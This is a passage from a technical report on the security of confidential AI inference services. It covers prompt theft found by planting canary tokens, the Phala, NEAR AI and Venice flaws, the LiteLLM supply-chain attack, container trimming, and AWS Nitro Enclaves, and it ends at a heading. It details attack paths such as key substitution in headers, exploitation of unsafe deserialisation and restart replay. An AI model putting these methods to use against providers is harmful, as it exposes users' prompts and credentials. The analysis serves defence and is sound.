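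But a different measurement stops an attack only if somebody compares it with an approved value and then refuses to connect or to release secrets. The customers' users could not do this in time, because the script ran before the containers started, when nobody could connect yet. The key service could have withheld the secrets, but the altered machines received them.

The reason is probably how dstack handles legitimate updates. An application keeps the same ID when its configuration changes so that it can still access its data. The key service therefore needs confirmation that the owner approved the new configuration. For the affected machines, which used what Phala calls its off-chain key service, an accepted API request was apparently enough.

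Machines on Phala's on-chain key service were not affected. Phala says only that they "use a different path the bug couldn't reach". In a design of this kind, the list of approved configurations is stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, and adding an entry requires a transaction signed with the owner's key. An API that does not hold that key cannot approve a new script. An attacker might still be able to restart the machine, but the key service would withhold the secrets because the new configuration would not be on the list.

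The owner's signature is the important part. A key service that checked signatures without a blockchain would also have blocked the June attack, though the blockchain adds a public record of every approval. Signing adds a step to each routine change, an owner who loses the key may be unable to update the machine, and a thief who steals it can approve anything. Signing still seems worthwhile for a machine with valuable secrets, because the owner's key is much easier to guard than every command in a fast-changing API.

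Most of Phala's repairs make the API more trustworthy without removing it from the trusted computing base. Its test suite now rejects any command that acts on a machine without an ownership check, and the company has reviewed all existing commands. It plans to move permission checks into a separate service that changes rarely, and to use a language model to look for suspicious request patterns. It also plans optional email or two-factor confirmation for sensitive changes to off-chain machines. Confirmation would stop a stranger who finds another bug of this kind, but Phala would presumably run the confirmation system, so customers would still depend on Phala. Phala lists outbound filtering, which could have kept the script from sending the secrets away, as longer-term work.

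### Zero data retention and the Dragos study

Most AI services don't offer attestation. Instead, they promise zero data retention (ZDR) to customers who worry about their prompts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) defines ZDR as not routinely storing prompts and responses once a request has been processed. Because the promise covers only what happens after processing, it doesn't shrink the trusted computing base. The same staff, software and network equipment still handle the prompt while the request is being processed.

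Dragos, an industrial security company, tested how well such promises hold. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November 2026 as *Three breaches, endless leaks*. From July to November, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials as bait, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts. Security researchers call these canary tokens. Each token appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have read that prompt or a copy of it.

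Attackers had compromised three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the providers at once. The providers were processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the customers' requests too.

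In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before a model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived. With confidential computing, an attacker at that point should get only ciphertext.

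Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." A provider could have kept its promise not to retain prompts and still have lost these, because the attacker copied them.

Canaries need no cooperation from the provider, but they reveal only thieves who use them. Suppose a thief steals 200 planted keys and tries each with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A thief who wants the text of the prompts and never tries the keys raises no alarm. Three is therefore a minimum, and the absence of alarms at the other providers is weak evidence that they were safe.

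### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes customers' requests to companies that run models. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), posted on 22 November, it announced that it had dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model) from ZDR eligibility. Dragos had flagged some of the providers involved, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

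The size of the second number suggests that the label had meant little. Customers could ask OpenRouter to send their requests only to ZDR endpoints, but OpenRouter is only now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also tracing network paths to find providers that forward requests to third parties, and it wants "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores an endpoint's status. Regular tests would be an improvement, but they would still miss thieves who ignore the bait.

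OpenRouter had still not named the three companies by 1 December, and Dragos did not name its three either. The two groups may differ, since OpenRouter acted on its own investigations. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), Andrew Miller, who has reviewed several confidential AI services as a volunteer, writes that the dropped providers were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. His source for the names is a post on X.

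Other evidence besides that post also points to Phala. Miller found that OpenRouter's traffic to the company ranged from about 40 billion to 75 billion tokens a day over the preceding month, then stopped after 11 November. OpenRouter's announcement also links to an incident report from Phala, but this is weaker evidence, because the same list includes notices from Together and Novita, and being listed does not mean that OpenRouter dropped a company.

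### November: a production server with its protection bypassed

Phala runs models only in trusted execution environments (TEEs), so an attacker who reached its network should have found nothing readable. Miller says the protection failed because the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode and because the attacker had got past Phala's outer defences through its monitoring dashboard, which the TEE did not protect. His source for the dashboard is Phala's detailed public incident report.

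Bypass modes usually exist so that developers can test software without the required hardware, or without waiting for attestation at every restart. They are harmless on a test machine with invented prompts, but on a production server they bring back most of the trusted parties that confidential computing had removed. For example, staff use a dashboard to see whether servers are overloaded or failing, and an intruder there should learn little more than that. Once the protection is off, the intruder may be able to reach the prompts through the dashboard, or through any other system that can connect to the server.

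Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. That is probably right about the hardware, but it makes the failure sound more accidental than it was. The ability to bypass the protection is part of the software's design, and anyone who can switch the bypass on, or forget to switch it off, is in the trusted computing base. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic going through software left in a development bypass mode.

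The simplest remedy is to leave the bypass out of the production image. An image that contains it then has a different measurement, so clients and key services can refuse it. Intel's TDX also has a debug mode, which lets the host read a guest's memory. An attestation shows when this mode is on, but that helps only if the verifier checks for it. In 2025 zkSecurity found that Phala's checks for debug mode were incomplete. Nothing connects that finding with the November breach, but in both cases a verifier could accept a machine that had lost its protection.

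Customers who came through OpenRouter would have had difficulty noticing any of this. They sent their prompts to OpenRouter, which chose the provider, so their own software had no attested connection to Phala's machine. Unless OpenRouter checked on their behalf, they could not have distinguished a server with its protection switched off from any other.

Miller also notes that confidential providers are overrepresented among the dropped companies. Together they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic of about 25 trillion tokens a day, and Phala's share works out at 0.16% to 0.3%. One company out of three is too few to conclude that such providers are less secure than others. A comparison with conventional providers of the same size would be fairer, but nobody seems to have made one.

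### Resellers and unannounced hops

Some of the leaks that Dragos found came from sellers on a marketplace for AI inference, without any break-in. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and some sellers had turned on request logging and kept the requests. The Hacker News reports that these sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand.

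Dragos sent one of the planted keys through a different company, but the key still reached this seller because that company was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The company has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos traced about 2,000 paths and found several hundred systems it could not identify, as well as a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Each company on a path can read the whole prompt and response, so each is in the trusted computing base, including those the customer has never heard of.

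Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". Prompts sent to American companies that host the same models triggered the same automated visits. In one case, somebody posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt. People opened it from six devices in Beijing and Shanghai within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

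MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, published an explanation on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's announcement. Its security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR, stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the paths it has confirmed, and says it found no sign that prompts or responses had otherwise reached third parties.

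This may well have been an innocent attempt to detect malicious links. But a security monitor that reads every request has the same access as the inference engine, and a retention policy written for the engine may not cover the monitor's logs. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious than MiniMax. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* records that Atlas Cloud told users of three of the models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed, which is sensible advice because a reseller cannot inspect the developer's logs.

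### Venice: a reseller with control of the answer key

End-to-end encryption should let a reseller pass on requests without being able to read them. Venice, which resells private inference from companies including Phala, offers an end-to-end encrypted service. In November 2026 a security researcher known as KTibow reported that the service's design left Venice able to read the answers.

Two keys are involved. The user's software encrypts the prompt to a public key that belongs to the protected machine, and only that machine can decrypt it. For the reply, the machine needs a public key from the user. Call the machine's key *M*, the user's key *U*, and encryption to a key Enc. The request then has two parts:

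Enc(*M*, prompt), *U*

The first part is safe from the reseller. The second is a header outside the encryption, and the machine encrypts its answer to whatever key that header contains. A dishonest intermediary could replace *U* with its own key, read the answer, and re-encrypt it for the user, who would see nothing unusual.

Miller adds that Venice's server normally rewrites this header on every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore substitute a key where the system already expects a change. KTibow also argued that Venice or Phala could use the weakness to recover the rest of a conversation, because an answer can repeat what came before it. Miller does not report that anyone did either of these things.

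Attestation would have passed throughout. The machine was running approved code, and that code trusted a field that an outsider had supplied. WhatsApp's auditors had found the same weakness in the unmeasured settings that Meta's machines read from their host. A better design puts the user's key inside the encrypted part:

Enc(*M*, prompt and *U*)

The reseller can still delay or drop this request, but it cannot replace *U* without also replacing the prompt, which it does not know. NEAR AI, another seller of confidential inference, designed the original format, and Phala kept it alongside its own newer format. Venice had described a service as "encrypted" even though users still had to trust Venice for every answer.

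### What the auditors and volunteers covered

Two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed dstack from 26 May to 13 June 2025. They spent at most 30 person-days, compared with the 115 that NCC Group spent on WhatsApp's service. They examined the program that handles keys and attestation inside each machine, the disk encryption tool, the attested connections, and the files Phala uses to build its operating system image. They assumed the attacker was a hostile host operator, as is usual in confidential computing. Several of their findings concern management functions or weak checks that could let such an operator back in.

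| Finding | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The firmware build trusted the virtual machine manager | The manager runs on the host, which the design treats as hostile |
| The production image contained the QEMU guest agent | This program normally lets a host send commands to a guest |
| The checks for debug mode were incomplete | A verifier could accept a machine whose memory the host can read |
| The attestation library did not check for revoked certificates | A verifier could accept evidence from hardware that has lost its good standing |
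| Pre-launch code could leak secrets on the default key service | Whoever supplies that code can reach the customer's secrets |

zkSecurity said Phala dealt with the findings promptly, though the last one reads like a warning of the June breach a year later. The consultants had recognised that pre-launch code was dangerous, but their audit did not cover Phala Cloud's management API, through which a stranger could replace that code. They also said they had overlooked some interactions with the key service, and recommended a separate audit of that service and of the library that verifies attestations.

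NEAR AI also uses this software, so Venice's encryption depends on it too. Miller knows of no other professional audit of it, and of no private inference provider that offers a bug bounty for it like the one Apple runs for Private Cloud Compute. Volunteers do most of the inspection by comparing the public source code with the attestations the machines produce. They look for ways the host could change what a machine runs, or what it can reach, without altering the attestation.

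This method is well suited to finding unmeasured inputs, but it would probably have missed the June flaw, which let the wrong person approve a new script. That script should have altered the measurements. To find such a flaw, a reviewer has to check who can authorise each change, which depends partly on management software that attestation doesn't cover.

Volunteers have still found real problems. Phillips identified the bypass mode before attackers exploited one. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, flagged an unprotected control route months before the attack described in NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), though it missed the two flaws that made the route exploitable. No one has to act on a warning posted to a public issue tracker, and these reviewers had no contract, deadline or right to see the system's non-public parts.

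Four volunteer reviews of Venice's encryption since March 2026 had missed the fault that KTibow reported. One was by Miller, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who had built a local program to encrypt requests to Venice. All four examined the same code, so they gave less assurance than four independent reviews would. KTibow had been investigating which companies serve the models that resellers offer, which may have made him more likely to ask what the company in the middle could change.

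## Packages: the NEAR AI breach and experiments in removing unused code

An operator can delete many of the packages on a model server, but not the inference engine, which has to process every prompt and generate every answer. In November 2026 an attacker got into one of NEAR AI's confidential servers through a flaw in the server's inference engine. The server's trusted execution environment (TEE) was working as designed, unlike the one at Phala.

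### What the attacker reached

NEAR AI runs its models with SGLang, an open-source inference engine. On 9 November the company reported that the attacker had used a flaw in SGLang to run their own code on one inference server, and had moved from there to other parts of its infrastructure.

| Data | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Requests on the breached server, including confidential ones | The attacker could have watched them on 8 November |
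| About 100 user accounts | The attacker downloaded names and email addresses, and some plan and balance details |
| 18 AI agents | The attacker retrieved chat history, settings and logs |
| API keys of two customers | The keys were exposed in logs, and NEAR AI has revoked them |
| Stored chats and uploaded files | NEAR AI found no sign of access |

Nobody has established whether the attacker read any confidential requests, and The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) describes this only as a possibility. Neither memory encryption nor attestation could have prevented the attacker from reading them, because the attacker's code ran inside a machine that had loaded the approved software.

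Much of the confirmed theft came from old systems. The 18 agents ran on a legacy deployment outside the TEE, and the account details came from an internal system behind a chat product that NEAR AI had already deprecated. The company took that product offline only after the breach. Doing so earlier would have removed a target without changing the inference servers.

### A control route without a password

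Besides accepting prompts, SGLang has control routes, which are addresses where an administrator can send it commands. One of these replaces the model's weights while the server is running, which is useful in training, when the weights keep changing. Miller explains that this route can turn the data it receives into running code. The flaw is a form of unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from a message whose format lets the sender include instructions, and those instructions run during the rebuilding.

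SGLang's developers meant an administrator password to protect the route, but NEAR AI never configured one. The only remaining barrier was NEAR AI's proxy, which decrypts each request and passes it to the engine. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker used a flaw in the proxy to get an outside request through to a control route.

A password, a safer data format or a correct proxy would each have stopped this attack. Removing the route would have been even better, because a server that runs one fixed model doesn't need new weights, and a command that swaps the weights of a running machine makes its attestation less meaningful.

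NEAR AI publishes its configuration files, so outsiders could see that the password was missing. In August, teemoon, which has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July, noted that the control routes needed no password. In September, it noted that the proxy was the only barrier between those routes and outside requests. In teemoon's words, the audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". The August finding should have been enough to prompt a fix, because setting a password takes little work and doesn't require knowing how an attacker would use the routes.

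This class of flaw was not new either. In May 2025, the security company Oligo disclosed an unsafe deserialisation flaw in vLLM, another popular engine. It then found the same code in SGLang, in a file that begins "Adapted from vLLM". The flaw at NEAR AI was apparently in a different part of the engine. When developers copy code between engines, two engines with different maintainers can have the same flaw, so switching engines may remove less risk than it seems to.

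NEAR AI has fixed SGLang on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the flaw to the project. It says it now analyses the inference software as rigorously as the TEE.

### How much of a container goes unused

SGLang has to stay, but many of the packages around it can be removed. In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a machine-learning container its task uses. They tested 15 containers built on TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two most popular machine-learning frameworks, with images from 2020 to 2022. Eleven trained or fine-tuned a model, and four served one to users.

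1. The researchers ran each container's task and recorded the requests its programs made to the operating system. These requests show which files the programs opened.
2. A tool called Cimplifier built a new container with only those files.
3. The researchers ran the task again to check that it still worked.
4. They scanned the original container for known vulnerabilities, then checked which of the affected files were still present in the smaller one.

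The new containers were 36% to 80% smaller, and 13 of the 15 lost more than half their size. They also had 66% to 99% fewer known vulnerabilities. The researchers compared three containers in detail and found no change in accuracy and almost no change in how long the task took. Smaller containers download faster, and one was ready in 59 seconds instead of 216.

The containers included 203 packages from Conda, a package manager popular with data scientists, but the tasks used none of them. At least half of the 538 packages from pip, Python's standard installer, were also entirely unused. Several containers included a 1.55-gigabyte NVIDIA library but mostly used one 155-kilobyte file from it.

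The four serving containers, which are the closest to an inference server, lost 93% to 99% of their known vulnerabilities. But the percentages for all containers look less impressive when the paper's figures are totaled by severity. Several containers came from the same image, so these totals count some flaws more than once.

| Severity | Before | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
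| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low | 4,620 | 875 | 81% |
| Negligible | 935 | 28 | 97% |

Removal worked worst on the most serious flaws, probably because many of them were in code that the tasks needed. One version of TensorFlow alone had 2 critical and 59 high-severity flaws. Removal again worked better on the serving containers, where it cut high-severity flaws from 156 to 23, but both critical flaws remained.

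### Why a vulnerability count is a weak measure of risk

One of the TensorFlow serving containers had 887 known vulnerabilities, and 462 of them were listed under one package, linux-libc-dev. This package contains header files, which compilers use and which describe the Linux kernel's interfaces. Scanners list the kernel's flaws under the package because it comes from the same source code. A container runs on its host's kernel and never executes the header files, so deleting them cuts the count by 52% but leaves the risk almost unchanged.

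The count can also be too low. Machine-learning packages made up 53% to 97% of the containers' size but had very few reported vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether these packages were more secure or whether fewer people had examined them. Later evidence suggests that fewer people had examined them. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covered 52 open-source language models and found that machine-learning packages presented the greatest risk among their dependencies. A simple count also does not separate flaws that threaten the secrecy of prompts from those that threaten only availability, such as denial of service, the most common type in that study at 32.5%.

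A scanner only detects flaws that somebody has already reported. NEAR AI told the SGLang project about the flaw in its software after the attack, so a scan a week earlier would probably have missed it. A scanner that only looks up packages in a vulnerability database would also have missed the lack of a password, which was a configuration fault. It is more useful to ask which code an outsider's input can reach and what that code can do.

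By that standard, deleting unused code matters less than the percentages suggest, since an attacker usually can't exploit a program that never runs. Deletion still helps somewhat, because an intruder who already has a foothold can use a leftover shell or download tool, and reviewers such as teemoon have fewer files to read in a smaller image. Deleting a package also removes the risk that its maintainer's next release will be malicious.

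### Cutting code inside the libraries

Cimplifier keeps or deletes whole files, so a large library stays in full even if a task uses only 1% of it. This is a serious limit for machine learning, because compiled libraries make up 93% of PyTorch's size.

*The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2025) therefore introduces Negativa-ML, a tool that removes code from inside them. Before the processor runs a new program on the GPU, it looks up that program by name through NVIDIA's driver. Negativa-ML records these names while a typical task runs, then keeps the blocks of GPU code that contain the named programs and overwrites the others with zeros. A GPU program may start another one that the processor never looks up, but the compiler puts both in the same block, so the tool keeps both. It removes unused processor code in a similar way.

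The researchers tested Negativa-ML, a tool that removes unused code, on PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers, a library for running language models. The tests covered ten tasks and more than 300 compiled libraries. Negativa-ML removed up to 75% of the GPU code and up to 72% of the CPU code, and made files up to 55% smaller. In the best cases, peak GPU memory use fell by 69.6% and running time by 44.6%. A tenth of the libraries contained up to 90% of the unused code, so an engineer could get most of the benefit by trimming only those libraries.

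The savings in memory and time justify using such a tool, but the security benefit is less clear. Some of the deleted GPU code was for other GPU generations, so the machine could never have loaded it. Removing CPU code matters more for security, because that code handles input from the network and an intruder may be able to reuse pieces of it. A stripped library also no longer matches the hash of the vendor's original, so anyone checking the image has to trust the tool or repeat its work. Some of NVIDIA's libraries are proprietary, which makes that check harder.

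### What can break

Zhang and colleagues first tried DockerSlim, a better-known tool for shrinking containers. It deleted GPU libraries that the programs load only while running, and the resulting containers did not work. The original version of Cimplifier also missed files in more complex tasks, so the researchers had to improve it before finishing the study.

A container that passes its test can still fail later, because these tools keep only what the test used. Zhang and colleagues consider this acceptable for machine learning, where a container normally does one job. Their argument is less convincing for a language model server. The engine may choose different GPU programs for very long prompts or large batches, and error-handling code runs only when something goes wrong. If a needed file is missing and nobody can log in to the server, the server may stay broken until somebody builds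 and approves a new image. The test traffic therefore has to include rare requests and deliberate failures.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a language model writes replacements for third-party packages using only Python's standard library. Simple modules worked after one or two attempts, but larger subsystems needed a developer to decide on the architecture first. The paper also cites earlier research showing that much imported Python code never runs and that this unused code contains a disproportionate share of vulnerabilities.

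A replacement written this way has no outside maintainer who could turn hostile, but it also has no outside users to find its mistakes. AI-written code with a missing check led to Phala's June breach. The approach seems reasonable for a small text-processing utility and a bad idea for a cryptographic library.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases

Anyone who can publish a new version of a package can put code on the machines that install it. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers and automated systems typically install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

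Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how they believe this happened. Their build system always ran the latest version of Trivy, a security scanner that Zhang and colleagues had also used, and attackers had compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the malicious scanner could read them. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI without changing the project's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

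LiteLLM version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, including during installation, so attackers could steal a build server's credentials even if the server never used LiteLLM. Version 1.82.7 ran its malicious code only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Both versions collected login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and environment variables, and sent them to the attackers.

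FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is the first public report of the attack. The company had installed LiteLLM unintentionally, as an indirect dependency of a code editor plugin. A bug in the malware made it start endless copies of itself, which crashed the computer and led an engineer to investigate. Without that bug, the attack would probably have lasted longer.

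FutureSearch also found that the malware tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters. Where it had enough permissions, it read every secret stored in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every server. One Python package could therefore give an attacker much of a cluster administrator's power.

Sources disagree about how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's follow-up analysis, *LiteLLM Hack*, counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index, so its longer period is safer for anyone checking their machines. LiteLLM also advises checking installations up to 16:00 UTC that day. The number of victims is unknown because one automated system can download a package many times.

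The stolen credentials led to further damage. VentureBeat reports that the attack led to the theft of four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The security vendor SOCRadar says an August 2026 analysis shows that the credential theft had begun five days earlier, with the compromise of Trivy, and maps exposure across more than 2,500 organisations.

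### Which installations escaped

Developers can pin a package, which means fixing the version their software installs. FutureSearch checked all 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM to see whether their version rules would have accepted the malicious releases.

| Rule for LiteLLM's version | Packages | Share | Accepted a malicious release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 283 | 12% | Yes |
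| Minimum version only | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Maximum version set too high | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| Maximum version below 1.82 | 74 | 3% | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | 9% | No |

In total, 88% would have accepted one. The malware reached only people who made a fresh installation while it was available, so the 88% figure does not measure how many of their users lost data. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version at the time.

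The malicious packages did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, because it pins its dependencies. They also did not affect people who installed the library from its source on GitHub, or applications with an existing lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in a build. A library's own lock file does not protect people who install the library, because they get whatever dependency versions its published rules allow.

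Pinning packages by version number alone left a small risk, because until July 2026 an attacker with stolen publishing credentials could add a new file to an old, trusted release on PyPI. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, and that it knew of no such attack. A lock file that also records each package's hash removes this risk, because the installer refuses a file with different contents. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed versions, does not record hashes.

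Pinning a package by hash keeps its future releases out of the trusted computing base until somebody chooses to upgrade. The pinned version stays in, along with its flaws. Many developers then wait too long to upgrade. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites a study in which 81% of projects kept outdated dependencies, even after security warnings.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM. A cooldown works only if somebody else installs or scans new releases earlier and reports the malicious ones. It can delay an urgent fix like the one NEAR AI needed for SGLang, so PyPI advises pairing it with vulnerability scans. Two common update tools already skip the wait for security updates.

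An image built with version 1.82.8 would have passed attestation once somebody approved its measurements. Signatures and build records can expose an upload that bypassed the normal process, as this one did.

Microsoft has since described attacks on LiteLLM gateways that companies had exposed to the internet. The attackers probably exploited flaws in genuine versions of the software, so pinning would not have protected a company that had pinned a flawed version. Patching the software and closing the management route would have been better defences.

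LiteLLM's releases may have been attacked again after March. On 30 November, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) listed a "LiteLLM supply chain attack" among the events of recent weeks. The vulnerability database entry *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (GCVE, 2026) contains conflicting reports about version 1.107.0. One advises treating every machine that installed it as compromised, but Amazon's scanner found nothing malicious in it.

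### Does the size of the trusted computing base matter?

In *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB* (2025), Ghosn (Microsoft) and Kogias (Imperial College London) argue that the purpose of a TEE is to prevent data from leaking. They see a small trusted computing base as only a means to that end, and one that has proved neither practical nor sufficient. Confidential virtual machines contain an entire operating system, and every library brings in others. They reviewed recent research and found no project that had formally verified all the code inside a TEE.

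They also point out that small systems can fail. In the Ahoi attacks, researchers sent false interrupts and similar notifications into protected machines. The attacks worked against both confidential virtual machines with a full operating system and Intel SGX systems deliberately kept small, because both had to respond to notifications from an untrusted host.

Since the hardware isolates a TEE from everything else, Ghosn and Kogias reason that every attack on it must come through an interface with untrusted code. They conclude that developers should concentrate on what each piece of code cannot do. In one of their examples, an inference engine uses libraries for vector arithmetic. These libraries pose no security risk, however large they are, if they cannot interact with the rest of the system.

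Their proposal is to divide the software inside a TEE into modules, with hardware enforcing the boundaries. An ordinary module would have no access to the network or to storage, and could not make arbitrary requests to the operating system or hypervisor. They describe two ways to connect the modules:

- A small trusted intermediary carries every message between modules and to the outside. AMD's SEV-SNP processors already support this arrangement.
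- Separate trusted modules handle the network and storage, and each ordinary module has fixed channels to only those it needs.

Attestation would cover the boundaries and channels as well as the code, so a client could check which modules can send data out. The idea is close to Rushby's separate boxes with fixed wires between them. Ghosn and Kogias propose it in a short position paper and do not report building or measuring such a system.

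The breach at NEAR AI supports their emphasis on interfaces. The attacker came in through a control route that should have been closed, and deleting hundreds of unused packages would have made no difference. A tool that removes only whole files might well have kept the route, because its code can share a file with code the engine needs. The LiteLLM malware also supports the argument, since it could not have sent stolen credentials anywhere from a module without network access. However, LiteLLM's gateway could not run in such a module, because its purpose is to contact outside companies, and it needs their access keys to do so.

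Part of the disagreement is about how to define the trusted computing base. If it includes everything inside the TEE, it includes a sealed-off arithmetic library. If it includes only parts that could break the stated property, the library is outside it for confidentiality, and the modules shrink the base without deleting code. The library would still be inside the base for the accuracy of answers, because it could return wrong results.

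Current engines run their packages in one process, so a malicious arithmetic library can do whatever the engine can. Isolating the packages would require dividing the engine into modules, and passing data between them would probably slow it down.

NEAR AI's proxy also had roughly the same job as the trusted intermediary, and the attacker got past it. Ghosn and Kogias acknowledge that the intermediary has to work correctly, and they describe it as a single small piece of code. Its size matters because, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975, people can inspect a small program thoroughly.

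The engine is the hardest part to fit into their argument, because it must read prompts and return answers. An attacker who takes over an engine with no network access can still open an ordinary customer account, send requests and make the engine put other people's prompts in the replies. A 1,000-token reply can hold a stolen prompt of the same length, and the intermediary would see only a normal reply going to the customer who requested it.

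Giving each customer a separate engine would prevent this but would be expensive. Engines process many customers' prompts together to keep the GPU busy, and a large model may leave no room in memory for a second copy. The weights are easier to protect than the prompts. An attacker would need 25 million answers of about 4 kilobytes each to copy a 100-gigabyte model, unless the engine has a faster way to send data out.

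## Network paths: AWS Nitro Enclaves and Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic

An attacker who has taken over a server still has to get the stolen data out. In June 2026 the script used to rob Phala's customers connected to an outside server, and nothing on the network blocked it. An operator can remove the outbound path, or narrow it so that a large theft takes longer and is easier to notice. Nitro Enclaves, a feature of AWS's rented servers, have no network connection of their own. Anthropic has to keep sending answers to customers, so it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

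### A virtual machine without a network card

A Nitro Enclave is a small virtual machine that a customer splits off from one of its EC2 servers, known as the parent. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported at launch that each enclave has its own kernel, memory and processor, and that the customer decides how much of the parent's capacity to give it. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no persistent storage, interactive login or external networking. It can communicate only with the parent, through a local socket (a channel between programs on the same physical server). Even the parent's root user cannot log in to the enclave or read its data.

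This removes the customer's own administrators from the trusted computing base for whatever the enclave handles. AWS stays in the base, as it does for its other Nitro servers.

An enclave loses all its data when it stops, so it needs its secrets again at every start. It gets them and then answers a request roughly as follows.

1. A developer packages the program as an enclave image, and the build tool prints the image's measurements. Whoever controls the decryption key adds those measurements to the key's policy in AWS's key service.
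2. Somebody on the parent starts the enclave. The hypervisor takes the assigned processor cores and memory away from the parent, and the platform measures the image as it loads.
3. The program in the enclave generates a pair of keys and asks for an attestation. Automata's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a vendor's guide, notes that the signed document can include a public key or a nonce as well as the measurements. Here it includes the new public key.
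4. The program has to send this document to the key service but has no network. It passes the message to a small forwarding program on the parent, which sends it on.
5. If the document passes the policy, the key service encrypts the secret to the enclave's public key, and the parent carries back a reply that it cannot open.
6. A user's request arrives at the parent, already encrypted to a key that exists only in the enclave. The parent passes it through the channel. The enclave decrypts it, does the work, and returns an encrypted answer the same way.

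### What the parent can still do

The parent carries every message, so its administrators can drop or delay any of them, and can stop the enclave at any time. They also see each message's timing and length. If a chatbot sends its answer one word at a time, message lengths reveal word lengths. The enclave can hide most of this by padding messages to a fixed size and sending them at fixed intervals, but this uses more bandwidth and slows answers.

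A hostile administrator can also attack an enclave by restarting it. If the enclave allows each user 100 requests a day and keeps the count in memory, a restart after the 99th request resets the count to zero. The administrator can also record an encrypted request and resubmit it after a restart, when the enclave has lost its record of answering it. A program that needs its records to survive a restart has to keep them with a service that the parent does not control.

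The local channel is a data path too, and the parent usually has internet access. Whether data can escape depends on which side is hostile:

| Program in the enclave | Parent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Hostile | Encryption protects the content, and the parent sees timing and size |
| Hostile | Honest | The parent forwards traffic only to the destinations on its list |
| Hostile | Hostile | The program hands over its data and the parent sends it anywhere |

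The protection in the second row helps against poisoned packages such as the malicious LiteLLM releases, but the customer could lose it by giving the enclave general network access through the parent. Anjuna, a security vendor, sells software that runs unmodified applications in an enclave and restores their network access, which makes enclaves much easier to adopt. A reviewer who hears that a service runs in a Nitro Enclave should therefore ask what traffic the parent forwards.

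### Debug mode

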